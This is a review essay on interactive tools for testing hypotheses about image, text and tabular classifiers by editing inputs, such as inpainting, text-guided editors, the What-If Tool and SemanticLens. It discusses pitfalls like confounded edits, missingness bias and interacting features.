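Kirchler and colleagues concede that confirmation bias may persist even when users can test their hypotheses, and this caveat therefore applies to all three tools. Someone who is sure that the smile classifier responds only to the mouth can keep editing mouths and never try changing the make-up. Yun's procedure offers a little more protection because users have to cover the parts they think are irrelevant, but they can still choose easy pictures or stop after the first success.

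### Describing the edit in words

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used image editors that follow written instructions. Most are diffusion models, which learn to produce pictures by removing random noise, guided by text. A user can type "replace the grass with snow" without painting a mask or searching for the right layer of a generator. Unlike the 2018 tool, these editors can add things as well as remove them, and a general-purpose editor can handle many subjects without a separate generator for each.

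*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, 2025) points to another advantage of text-guided models. With older generators, somebody often has to inspect the controls one by one to work out what each does, for example that one adds eyeglasses. This takes time and, in medicine, an expert. Text-guided models also offer a wider range of features to change.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chest X-rays. It adds a finding the user names, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, to a real scan. It combines an existing X-ray generator and an existing image-editing method, so the researchers did not have to train a new model. An edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card and less than thirty on an ordinary processor.

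To check the edits, Cooke and colleagues had a radiologist and a radiology resident examine 800 edited scans, 400 each, without knowing what the editor had been asked to add. The readers judged about 93% of the scans realistic. For six of the eight findings, they saw the requested change in 89% to 99% of cases. They saw it less often for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), and the researchers dropped both from the rest of the study. The 800 scans included no real ones, so we don't know how many real scans the readers would have called unrealistic.

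The researchers then tested four existing classifiers on sets of seven scans: a scan with no reported findings and six copies, each with one finding added. Adding one finding changed the scores for all the others, whereas a classifier that recognised each condition by its own signs should mostly raise its score for the added finding. The effect was especially strong in one classifier, ElixrB, whose scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs (oedema) rose by 58 to 75 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues infer that the classifiers use one illness as a shortcut for detecting another, perhaps because sick patients often have several problems at once.

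However, the editor made the same kind of association. When asked to add oedema, it also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases, and it did so in 35% to 50% of cases for every other finding. A classifier that then reported an enlarged heart might have been right. The researchers measured this problem and discussed it openly, unlike those behind the earlier demonstrations. They also trained a classifier on a mixture of real and edited scans, and it depended much less on these shortcuts. In tests on scans from two collections, it separated patients with a condition from those without it 3% to 19% better than a classifier trained only on real scans. This is some evidence that the shortcuts were real, although the extra variety in the training scans might have helped anyway.

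Other medical editors have made changes that are harder to notice. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) gives an example in which using existing editors to add oedema to a chest X-ray also changed the age and race that other software predicted from the image. A radiologist looking for oedema could easily miss this.

General-purpose image editors do not always follow their instructions, as *SafetyPairs* (2025) found with Flux Kontext, so several recent systems check each edit before using it. In *SafetyPairs*, a language model writes about five yes-or-no questions for each edit, some about what should have changed and others about what should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited picture, and the system rejects the edit if any answer is wrong.

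*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures, and it checks its edits more directly. Software outlines the object to be edited, such as seagulls that the editor should turn into pigeons. It then compares the original and edited pictures and requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside. This catches an editor that repaints the sky along with the birds, but it can miss an unwanted change inside the outline, such as pigeons that are smaller than the seagulls. The question-based check could catch that if one of its questions was about size.

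An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), states that current editors keep changes more local than tools based on generators like StyleGAN2. That is plausible, but the edits still need automatic checks, which shows that keeping them local remains a problem.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a system meant to give users simpler controls. Users can switch named concepts on and off, and the system changes the relevant parts of the picture while trying to preserve the rest. The classifier is built into the generator, which makes the edits easier to control but means that users are investigating a specially constructed classifier rather than one already in use.

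### Letting a program choose the tests

Once edits can be described in words, a language model can propose them, and the person no longer has to. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automated roughly what a user does in the 2018 inpainting tool. One model lists the concepts it sees in a picture, another finds their outlines, and an inpainting model removes them one at a time. For each concept k in a picture x, the system records

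s = f(x) − f(x̃ₖ)

where x̃ₖ is the picture without the concept and f is the score of the class originally predicted. A large positive value means that the score fell a lot when the concept disappeared.

OCCAM repeats this for thousands of pictures and stores the results so that users can ask about a whole class. This addresses the main weakness of the dock example, which relied on a single photograph. In a summary for macaws, removing concepts such as "parrot", "tropical bird" and "plumage" caused the largest average drops, while removing the beak or the eye made little difference. This suggests that the classifier does not depend mainly on the beak and eye, but size could also explain the difference, because removing the "parrot" removes the whole bird, while an eye covers very few pixels. The system records the area of each concept so that users can take size into account.

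Averages raise the same difficulty that Kirchler and colleagues found with smiles. One of OCCAM's measures, the percentage drop in confidence, counts every rise in the score as zero, so a concept that lowers the score in half the pictures and raises it in the other half would appear to have a moderate effect in one direction. A user who suspected this could check the individual changes in the stored results.

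OCCAM works through a list of concepts, whereas SAIA, the system presented in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), automates the whole testing loop. Its language model proposes a hypothesis, generates or edits pictures to test it, and uses the scores to choose the next test. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate procedure generates new pictures with and without the suspected feature. If the scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA has to revise the conclusion and start again. In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model responded to teddy bears in educational settings. The new pictures did not support this, and SAIA moved towards the narrower explanation that the model responded to a child interacting with the bear.

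Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted biases, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach in the background. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better after several rounds of revision. They also predicted it better than descriptions from similar systems that did not check their conclusions, though the advantage was modest. In one set of comparisons, a language model judge preferred SAIA's description about 60% of the time, when 50% would mean no preference.

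The researchers planted two biases in each of ten additional models. Five of these models required both features, for example a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both in 80% of cases. The other five responded to either feature, and SAIA found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped looking once it had found one. A version without the self-check never found both features in either group. People who test by hand could easily make the same mistake, since they have little reason to look for a second explanation once the first one works.

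SAIA also examined two widely used models with no planted biases. It reported that CLIP, which matches pictures with text, recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, responds more strongly to pedestrians when there is a crosswalk. Its descriptions predicted which newly generated pictures would score high or low, but results on real street scenes might differ.

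Automation does not remove confirmation bias. SAIA did worse when the planted bias went against common associations, as with an apron detector that responded only to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's learned associations limited the hypotheses it generated and may have introduced confirmation bias. However, SAIA must also test pictures without the suspected feature, which none of the three earlier tools requires a human user to do.

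## What else have interactive tools let users change?

Researchers have also built tools that let users change the values in a table, the words in a sentence, the examples a network learns from, and the activity of units inside a network. Some of these controls let users test a hypothesis, because the result can show that it is wrong, while others respond to the user's actions but only display more information.

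### Values in a table

Tables are the simplest case because each column has a name and a meaning. A user who suspects that a loan model depends on income can enter a different income and run the model again. Prospector, a tool from 2016, let people change individual values in this way. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) present a similar tool from Google that works with many kinds of model. They say that Prospector assumes the columns are independent, whereas their tool can also examine combinations of related columns.

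The main example uses census records and a neural network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One person had a capital gain (a profit from selling assets) of $3,411, and the network gave a score of 0.336 for high income. When the user changed the gain to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991. This result supports the hypothesis that larger gains raise the score, and many users would stop testing there.

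The What-If Tool can also look for the most similar person in the data whom the network classified differently. By default, it measures the distance between two people, a and b, as

d(a,b) = Σ |aⱼ − bⱼ| / σⱼ + Σ pₖ

The first sum covers the numeric columns and divides each difference by σⱼ, the standard deviation of that column. The second sum covers the categorical columns, such as occupation, where the two people differ. pₖ is the probability that any two people in the data share a value in column k, so an unusual difference counts for more than a common one.

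The nearest person with a high-income prediction was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had a capital gain of zero, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger gains always raise the score. Plotting the score across a range of capital gains showed that the network had learned to associate small gains with low income and large gains with high income, while a gain of zero, which 90% of people had, did not clearly indicate either. The single edit had correctly shown the effect of changing the gain from $3,411 to $20,000, but it wrongly suggested that the score rises with every increase in capital gain.

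Wexler and colleagues also describe a researcher at a large technology company who examined a model already in use. The researcher edited values by hand, then plotted how the output changed with each feature. One feature's plot was flat for every record, although the researcher had expected that feature to have a large effect. This suggested that the model was ignoring the feature, and a search of the code turned up a bug that kept it from reaching the model. The case is particularly convincing because the test result contradicted the researcher's expectation and the bug was independent evidence that the result was right.

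In another case, the tool led its users to a hypothesis they had not considered. A group of MIT students trained a model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whether to search or frisk people they had stopped. The students expected age, gender and race to matter. But when they looked up the nearest record with the opposite prediction, it was often identical apart from the date, the time and the officer's ID number. They concluded that the officer was the most important input to their model. They could easily have missed this if they had edited only the features they already suspected.

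### Words and sentences

Sentences are almost as easy to edit. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) used their Language Interpretability Tool to study how a classifier of film reviews handled the word "not". The classifier was right about all 56 reviews containing the word, but this did not show that its predictions depended on the negation. One negative review read "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", and a heat map over the words suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important.

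The researchers tested this with two edits. Deleting "not" produced a strongly positive prediction, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" produced a mildly positive one. The edits showed that both words affected the prediction. They also showed the direction of each effect, which the heat map had not. But both were positive tests, since they changed words that the map had marked. Editing an unmarked word, such as "gangster", would have tested whether the map had missed a word that mattered.

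The tool can also compare results across a whole dataset. Tenney and colleagues tested a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Their sentences mentioned a person's occupation and another participant, such as a technician and a customer. They selected occupations where fewer than a quarter of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns but only 37.5% of the time for female ones. Testing many sentences gives a much better idea of how widespread such a bias is than comparing two, though a single pair might be enough to suggest it.

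A user can also intervene after the model has started to produce its answer. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, describe a tool for finding errors in translation models. In their example, a German sentence about journeys beginning when it gets dark in the streets came out in English as "when it gets to the streets". The model had left out *dunkel*, the German for "dark". The user considered a fault in each of the model's five stages:

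1. Encoding turns the German words into lists of numbers. The list for *dunkel* was close to those for similar uses of the word in the training data, so this stage seemed to work.
2. Decoding represents the English words produced so far. Similar points in the training data led to "dark" or "darkness", as they should.
3. Attention links the English sentence to the relevant German words. The link to *dunkel* was strong.
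4. Prediction gives each possible next word a probability. Here "to" came out slightly ahead of "dark".
5. Search keeps a few of the most probable partial translations and discards the rest. It never considered "dark".

The user then clicked on "dark" to force the model to use it, and the model completed the sentence correctly. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the search was probably too narrow. Some of their evidence comes from inspecting the five stages without changing anything, which can rule out a hypothesis if the user knows what a fault would look like. The rest comes from forcing the word, an intervention that showed the model could finish the sentence once it had "dark". It did not show that a wider search would have chosen "dark". The user could have tested that by widening the search and translating the sentence again.

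*KnowledgeVIS* (2024) presents a tool for making similar comparisons between fill-in-the-blank prompts for language models. For example, a user could change "nurse" to "surgeon" in a sentence and see whether the model fills the blank with a different pronoun.

### Why photographs were harder

Software often stores tables and sentences in the same units that a person wants to change. Changing one cell of a table leaves the others unchanged. A photograph is stored as millions of colour values, with no single value for "age" or "grass", so changing a feature that a person would recognise means changing thousands of values together. In the What-If Tool, for example, users can edit any number or category, but they can edit a picture only by replacing it with another one.

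When software divides a picture automatically, the segments may not match anything meaningful, a problem that Cabrera and colleagues raised. Sokol and Flach's *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), which shares its title with the 2019 toolkit paper, recommends letting users merge and split the segments until they match parts such as a dog's ears or tail. Users can also group words into phrases or numbers into ranges, but they often don't need to.

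This is why Cabrera and colleagues needed inpainting, and Kirchler and colleagues needed a generator, to make the kind of edits to images that users can make to text by typing. Even a precise edit may not be sensible. For example, a user can edit a table to give a 20-year-old thirty years of work experience.

### The training data

All the changes described so far leave the model itself alone. Hohman, Hodas and Chau (2017), in *ShapeShop*, instead let users change what a network learns from and train it again, which takes only moments because the pictures are small and simple. A user of ShapeShop works as follows:

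1. She chooses the classes to include, such as lines, circles and squares.
2. She chooses one of two types of network and a few settings.
3. The software trains the network and generates a picture for each class.
4. She changes the classes and compares the new pictures with the old ones.

The software generates a picture by keeping the trained network fixed, starting with an image that may be entirely black, and adjusting its pixels to raise the score for one class. The result is meant to show what the network has learned to detect.

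In the main example, the user trained a network to distinguish a vertical line from a horizontal one. The picture for the vertical line contained a dark horizontal band, which suggested that the network recognised one line partly by the absence of the other. This works well when there are only two classes. The user expected that adding solid and hollow circles would force the network to learn more about the lines, and the dark bands faded. The correlations between the generated pictures and the original lines rose to 0.52 and 0.53, and then to 0.59 and 0.57 when the user added two classes of random noise.

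All the networks were more than 99% accurate, so users could not have told them apart by accuracy alone. ShapeShop lets users test a hypothesis about training, because they can predict what adding a class will do and then see whether they were right. It provides weaker evidence about how a trained network classifies pictures, because users have to interpret a generated image. Showing the network a cross would be a more direct test. If the network relies on the absence of a horizontal line, adding one should lower its score for "vertical line".

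Hohman and colleagues presented ShapeShop as work in progress and had not yet evaluated it with users.

### Features inside the network

A user can also change how the network processes a picture instead of editing the picture itself. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemanticLens, a current tool for doing this. It works with image classifiers and with vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. These networks contain thousands of components whose activity depends on the picture.

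The first of SemanticLens's two views is a map that places components with similar meanings close together. Typing "pasta" brings up one component that the software links to carbonara and another it links to dough. A user worried about copyright notices could search for "watermark". The search helps her find a component to test, but it does not show whether that component affects any particular prediction.

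The second view makes a test possible. It ranks the components by their contribution to one prediction and gives the user a control for each. If a is a component's activity, the tool replaces it with

a′ = a(1 + m)

where the user chooses m between −1 and 1. Setting m to −1 switches the component off, 0 leaves it unchanged and 1 doubles its activity. The tool then displays the new prediction beside the old one.

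Labarta and colleagues demonstrate this on a picture of a melanoma, a type of skin cancer, with the word "regular" added. The medical model misclassified the picture. The component that contributed most seemed to respond to text, and when the user switched it off, the prediction changed back to "melanoma". This tested the user's hypothesis, because the prediction could have stayed the same. The case was a favourable one, though, since the added word was an obvious possible cause of the error.

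Changing the network in this way avoids having to fill a hole in a picture convincingly, but the user can only infer what a component responds to from the example pictures and words that the software associates with it. She can misread these, much as she might misread a heat map. Switching the component off shows that it mattered to this prediction, but not that "text" is the right description of it or that the model would work well on other pictures without it. Removing the word from the picture would be a useful second test, because it would change the text itself and not just the component.

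Most earlier tools for exploring the inside of image networks let users browse visualisations. Ulrich and Fong, in *Interactive Visual Feature Search*, mention several, including *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) and *Activation Atlas* (2019). They write that such tools generally work with only a few networks that the tools' developers chose in advance, and that researchers rarely use them because adapting them to a new model takes too much effort.

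Ulrich and Fong's own tool, Visual Feature Search, works with most modern image models. The user highlights part of a picture and chooses a layer of the network. The tool takes the numbers that the network computes for the highlighted region at that layer, q, and compares them with the corresponding numbers for regions of other pictures, d, using cosine similarity:

cos θ = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A value close to 1 means the network represents the two regions in nearly the same way. The tool computes the numbers for the whole collection beforehand, so it can search 50,000 pictures in about a quarter of a second.

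In one demonstration, Ulrich and Fong used a chest X-ray of a patient with an enlarged heart, which the classifier had diagnosed correctly. When they highlighted the heart, the most similar regions tended to come from other patients with the same condition. When they highlighted a lung, regions from patients with and without the condition were about equally similar. They take this to suggest that the diagnosis is linked to the heart region.

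That may be right, but the search does not test it, because the user never alters the X-ray to see whether the diagnosis changes. Enlarged hearts look alike, so a network could represent them in similar ways even if its diagnosis depended on something else. A search can provide evidence against a hypothesis about which regions the network represents as similar, but the user would still have to change something to test what causes a prediction. Ulrich and Fong describe the tool as qualitative and recommend combining it with quantitative analysis.

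### Questions in ordinary language

Some people would find it easier to ask a question than to edit a table. Sokol and Flach built a device called Glass-Box that answers spoken or typed questions about a model that rates people's credit as good or bad. The user scans a card describing one of ten fictional applicants and can correct the details by saying, for example, "I am 27 years old, not 45." She can then ask several kinds of question:

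- "Why?" asks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision.
- "Why despite?" asks for a change that leaves certain features alone.
- "Why given?" asks for a change that involves certain features.
- "What if?" asks what the model would decide after a change that the user specifies.

Only "What if?" reproduces the testing loop, because the user chooses the change and can predict the answer. With the other questions, the software searches for a change within limits the user sets. Their answers can still show the user something she had not thought of, as the nearest records did for the MIT students. Glass-Box can also answer "Is the decision fair?" by checking whether changing a protected characteristic, such as gender, would reverse the decision.

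Glass-Box used a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple questions about the applicant. Sokol and Flach could therefore read correct answers directly from the model, which they could not have done with a deep network. "What if?" questions work with any model, because they only require running it on a changed record. However, someone who asks enough of these questions may learn how to game the model or even copy it.

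Sokol and Flach collected comments from visitors at an AI conference and a public science festival, but did not compare Glass-Box with other kinds of explanation. They note that software can lose track of what a follow-up question refers to. Because a complete conversational system is hard to build, they suggest that researchers first test their ideas in "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person secretly stands in for the software.

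### How developers build and evaluate these tools

Labarta and colleagues argue that the main obstacle now is turning explanation methods into systems that people can use repeatedly. They propose a general design with separate parts for the user interface, the explanations, the model and the data, and a fifth part that coordinates the others and controls access. Developers can then replace an explanation method without rebuilding the interface.

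Two of their requirements matter especially for testing hypotheses. The system should respond within about a second, which is why SemanticLens does its slowest calculations in advance. It should also record which version of the model and data produced each result. Otherwise, a user who compares today's score with last week's may think her edit caused a difference that came from an update to the model.

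More interactivity does not always make a tool better, though. An early version of the What-If Tool rearranged its display of the data whenever the user moved a certain control. Users found this confusing, and Wexler and colleagues replaced the display with simpler charts and tables. They had also hoped to reach journalists and activists, but the tool required a trained model and a dataset, so most of its users already had some experience with machine learning.

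*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 papers and found 95 interactive interfaces and 47 non-interactive ones. It counts changing the level of detail or asking for more information as interaction, so not all of the 95 let users edit inputs. Tables were the most common type of data (61 papers), followed by images (26) and text (19). Many of the interfaces were for medicine and finance, which rely heavily on tables and, in medicine, on scans. Ease of editing cannot be the only reason for these differences, because text is easier to edit than images but appeared in fewer papers.

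Controlled experiments were the most common type of study in the review, with 53. About 30 papers measured users' trust, while only 14 measured how well people performed a task. As in the heat-map studies, higher trust need not mean better performance. The figures probably make the field look better tested than it is, because Cappuccio and colleagues looked for papers that included a user study. Their search would have excluded a tool like ShapeShop, which had only plans for a user study.

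Labarta and colleagues show that a SemanticLens user can switch off a component and correct a prediction. They also leave for future work whether such systems improve people's understanding of a model.

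## What does a changed prediction show?

When a score changes after an edit, the model has responded to something in that edit. The effect of the edit, f(x′) − f(x), measures the response to all the differences between the original picture x and the edited picture x′. The person making the edit usually wants to test only one of them.

### Confounded edits

Suppose a user wants to know how much adding make-up raises a smile classifier's score, but her editing tool also turns up the corners of the mouth whenever it adds make-up. The table gives invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four versions of one face.

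| | Original mouth | Changed mouth |
|---|---|---|
| No make-up | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Make-up | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The user sees only two of the four faces, the original, which scores 0.05, and the one with both changes, which scores 0.85. She concludes that make-up raises the score by 0.80, but it raises it by only 0.25, whether the mouth has changed (0.85 − 0.60) or not (0.30 − 0.05). The change to the mouth accounts for the other 0.55.

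Her edit is confounded, meaning that it changes something besides the feature under test. Testing more faces would not fix this, because the tool would move the mouth every time and the average would stay too high. A confounded edit can also hide an effect. If the tool had turned the corners of the mouth down, the two changes might have cancelled out, and she would have concluded that make-up does not matter.

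*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) reports that when standard image generators alter a smile, eye colour or hair, they often alter the clothing, background or lighting too. Careful editing by hand does not always prevent this. When Kirchler and colleagues darkened the skin and hair of one face, their smile classifier's prediction went from very uncertain to a confident "not smiling", but the edit had also made the eyes somewhat larger. In another test, adding make-up surprisingly moved a perceived-gender classifier's prediction towards "male", perhaps partly because the edit had also brightened the lighting.

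### Pictures unlike anything in training

Even an edit that changes only the intended region can mislead, because something has to replace the original content. A network trained on ordinary photographs has not been trained to score a photograph with a black rectangle in it, but it will produce a score anyway. Researchers call inputs that are unlike the training data out-of-distribution.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this problem in ResNet-50, the classifier that Yun used. They divided photographs into small squares and blacked out some of them. When they did this to a photograph of a flatworm, the classifier's answers included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". It gave wrong answers whether they blacked out the most important-looking squares, the least important-looking ones or a random selection. Someone who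 had covered only the worm's head would probably have missed this and concluded that the head was essential.

The same thing happened across 10,000 photographs. When the researchers blacked out half of each picture at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, most of the new predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. Filling the squares with an average colour or with random colours gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly tell what an entirely blurred picture showed, so blurring had not removed all the information.

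These results strengthen the suspicion that the mask itself helped change the prediction for Yun's coffee mug to "pill bottle". However, scattering dozens of small black squares over a picture disrupts it more than covering one object does, and the bias was weaker when Jain and colleagues used very large squares. The prediction for Yun's soccer ball also stayed the same when everything else in the picture was covered.

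In a test closer to what a user would do, Jain and colleagues blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether a network still listed the same other objects. They compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into squares and processes them as a set. With a transformer, researchers can leave squares out instead of filling them with something else. The transformer's list of other objects changed less. Some objects may be harder to recognise without a person nearby, but that should affect both networks, so at least part of the difference probably came from the black patches.

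Someone who can only submit pictures to a finished system cannot leave squares out. Blacking them out isn't enough either, even if the system is a transformer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example in which a transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible.

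#### What an unnatural edit measures

Hooker and colleagues had objected that when a score falls after part of the input is replaced, nobody can tell whether the cause was the missing information or the strangeness of the new input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply that for a given trained model, the replacement clearly caused the fall. But they point out that the user wanted to learn what the model had picked up from its training data, and its response to a strange input depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers it started from and the settings its designers chose.

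Their example is a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure the importance of a word, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder and calculates

f(word) − f(placeholder)

No training example contained the placeholder, so the model cannot have learned the second score from the data, yet that score affects the explanation of every word.

Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing words from sentences, using language models trained to classify text. Although they removed the same words each time, the loss of accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points between some methods. Next, they trained models on a mixture of normal texts and texts with most of the words missing. These models coped much better with missing words, by up to 22.9 points, and it hardly mattered how the researchers removed them. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only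 0.7 points on average.

The retraining also changed how important words seemed to be. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the researchers searched many random selections of words for those whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. Removing them lowered confidence by about 56 points in the ordinary models but only 32 in the retrained ones. Part of the 56-point drop may therefore reflect the strangeness of the shortened texts. The comparison is imperfect because retraining produces a different model, which may use different words. Retraining is also of limited use to an auditor who wants to understand the model in use, since a retrained copy may behave differently.

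Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy that leaves the network alone and adjusts its outputs. If z is the list of raw outputs, the adjusted list is

R(z) = Wz + b

The method sets W and b so that a masked input tends to get the same class as the complete one. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. The adjustment treats every change of class as an error, even one caused by covering the tumour, so it could also weaken a real effect that someone is testing for.

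#### Choosing what to put in the gap

The effect of removing a feature also depends on what replaces it, even in a very simple model. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by −wᵢxᵢ, while adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by wᵢ/2 on average. A pixel that is already black (xᵢ = 0) therefore has no effect in the first test but may have a large one in the second. Both results are correct, because the first test compares the pixel with black and the second compares it with something brighter. A claim about "removing" a feature is therefore incomplete without a description of what replaced it.

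Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 heat-map methods on a ResNet-50. They replaced the pixels each method rated most important with a fill and measured how quickly the score fell. The methods' ranking depended strongly on which fill was used. None of the existing fills they tested both removed the information and kept the picture natural, and inpainting did not solve the problem. Most fills were not neutral either, since the classifier confidently assigned classes to pictures made only of the fill.

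The shape of a deleted region can also reveal the class, according to earlier work cited in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026). For example, if a user cuts out a bird and fills the hole with smooth blue, a bird-shaped patch may remain.

Modern editors leave fewer obvious traces, and there is some evidence that the effects of their edits are not just artefacts. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used a text-guided editor to remove single objects from photographs, and measured how this changed the answers of eight models that answer questions about pictures. Removing an object shifted the answers more than telling the same editor to preserve the picture did, so passing a picture through the editor does not explain the whole shift. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the filled-in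 region, because an editor that removes nothing has no hole to fill.

### Features that stand in for each other

A score that stays the same is just as easy to misread. Cabrera's ballplayer remained a ballplayer without his ball, glove or base, possibly because the uniform and pose were enough. Suppose that another classifier recognises ballplayers by either the glove or the uniform, and gives these invented scores:

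| Picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 |
| Glove removed | 0.88 |
| Plain clothes instead of uniform | 0.89 |
| Both changes | 0.10 |

The two edits lower the score by 0.02 and 0.01 when made separately, but by 0.80 when made together. The combined edit shows that the classifier needs one of the two features, though each is redundant while the other is present. A user who made only the separate edits would conclude that neither feature matters.

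The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts that can be changed. The menus in the study by Panigrahi and colleagues could produce 64 birds, but participants usually changed one part at a time and restored it before changing the next. Someone who always did this would see only seven of the birds, including the original. Changing one part at a time helps avoid confounded edits, but it cannot reveal redundancy.

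An unchanged prediction can also give false reassurance when the edit leaves a related feature alone. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a text-guided editor to change sex-related features of faces, such as facial hair and the jawline, and checked whether a classifier's predictions changed. For a classifier of blond hair, one training method reduced the share of changed predictions from 10.3% to 2.5%. But among people with the same true hair colour, the largest gap between men and women in how often the classifier gave a particular answer grew from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

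Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which differ between men and women on average but which the edits were not meant to change. A classifier could ignore the jawline, pass the editing test and still treat men and women differently because of their hair. The test gave information about the features it changed, but it could not establish that the classifier was fair to both groups.

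### Effects that depend on the rest of the picture

In the make-up example, make-up added 0.25 to the score whatever the mouth was doing. Features often don't combine so neatly. To check, a user needs all four scores:

I = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

For make-up and the mouth, I = 0.85 − 0.30 − 0.60 + 0.05 = 0, so the two effects add up. For the ballplayer, treating each change as a feature, I = 0.10 − 0.88 − 0.89 + 0.90 = −0.77, so almost all of the drop comes from combining the changes. When I is not zero, the features interact, so no single number describes the effect of either one.

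Kirchler and colleagues found signs of interaction in their flower classifiers. One classifier distinguished black-eyed Susans from sunflowers. Among flowers with almost identical petals, it predicted "black-eyed Susan" when the centre was darker and slightly smaller. But other edits showed that a large centre was not enough for "black-eyed Susan" and a small one was not enough for "sunflower". A second classifier, which separated oxeye daisies from Californian poppies, relied mainly on colour. But when a flower had a daisy's white petals and yellow centre and a shape more like a poppy's, it classified the flower as a poppy with moderate confidence. These classifiers had learned from only 86 and 113 photographs, so their rules may be unusually quirky.

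Some apparent interactions come from the scoring scale. Many classifiers first compute a number of any size and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1. With the common logistic function, adding 1 to that number raises a score of 0.50 to 0.73 but a score of 0.95 only to 0.98. The same edit can therefore seem important on a picture with a score near 0.50 and unimportant on one with a score already near 1.

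The smile classifier used a similar squeezing function. Darker skin and hair flipped a very uncertain prediction on one face, while darker skin made no difference to a very confident "smile" prediction on another. The squeezing may explain part of that contrast, but it cannot explain why make-up raised the score on some faces and lowered it on another, because squeezing never reverses the direction of a change.

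*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) groups detections from two sets of images by the score each had before any deletion, and compares the sets only within each group. Any remaining difference is less likely to come from one set having weaker detections to begin with.

### From one picture to a rule

A single edited picture can disprove the claim that a smile classifier never responds to make-up, provided the edit alters only the make-up and the score changes. The claim that make-up raises smile scores is harder to establish because it is about faces in general, and one face is only an example.

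To test a general claim, a user can repeat the edit on n pictures and average the effects:

(1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)]

She can also count how many predictions change, as Jung and colleagues did. In their second set of faces, an ordinary smile classifier changed its prediction for about 26 of 144 pairs (18.1%). With so few pairs, chance alone could move that figure by around six percentage points in either direction.

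The pictures also need to resemble those that the claim is about. Jung and colleagues started with 632 edited pairs in this set and 720 in the other, and five people judged whether each edit was correct. They kept the pairs with at least three favourable votes, which left 144 and 230. The result describes faces that the editor could change convincingly, and these may differ from the rest. The object-removal study had a similar problem. Its program searched for small, removable objects, and only 35.5% and 41.1% of the candidates in its two datasets passed the automatic checks.

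A user working by hand also selects pictures, but less visibly. If she prefers pictures whose predictions are easy to flip, she will choose ones with uncertain predictions, and the effects she finds will be larger than usual.

### Edits by hand and by program

Testing many pictures by hand takes a long time, which is a good reason to automate the edits. Kirchler and colleagues compared their own edits with automatic ones that followed a learned direction. They built the make-up direction as follows:

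1. They trained a classifier on celebrity photographs labelled for heavy make-up.
2. They generated 25,000 faces from random latent codes and used the classifier to label them.
3. They fitted a simple model, logistic regression, to predict the label from the latent code. Its weights gave a direction, d, in which make-up becomes more likely.
4. They moved the code of a new face along that direction, v′ = v + λd, where v is the original code and λ sets the size and sign of the change.

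This procedure doesn't separate make-up from the features that tend to accompany it. If faces with make-up also smile more often, moving a face towards make-up also moves it towards a smile. The automatic make-up edits did change the face's shape and expression, as in the invented example. They also obscured a result that the researchers had found by hand, in which more make-up on one face led to a prediction of "not smiling".

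The comparison favours hand editing, but the researchers built the automatic method themselves by simplifying earlier work. Newer methods try to avoid its faults. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) aims to generate faces of one sex without giving them the hair colours typical of that sex in the training data. Its researchers had to choose hair colour as the association to break, so a user could remove a confound this way only if she already suspected it.

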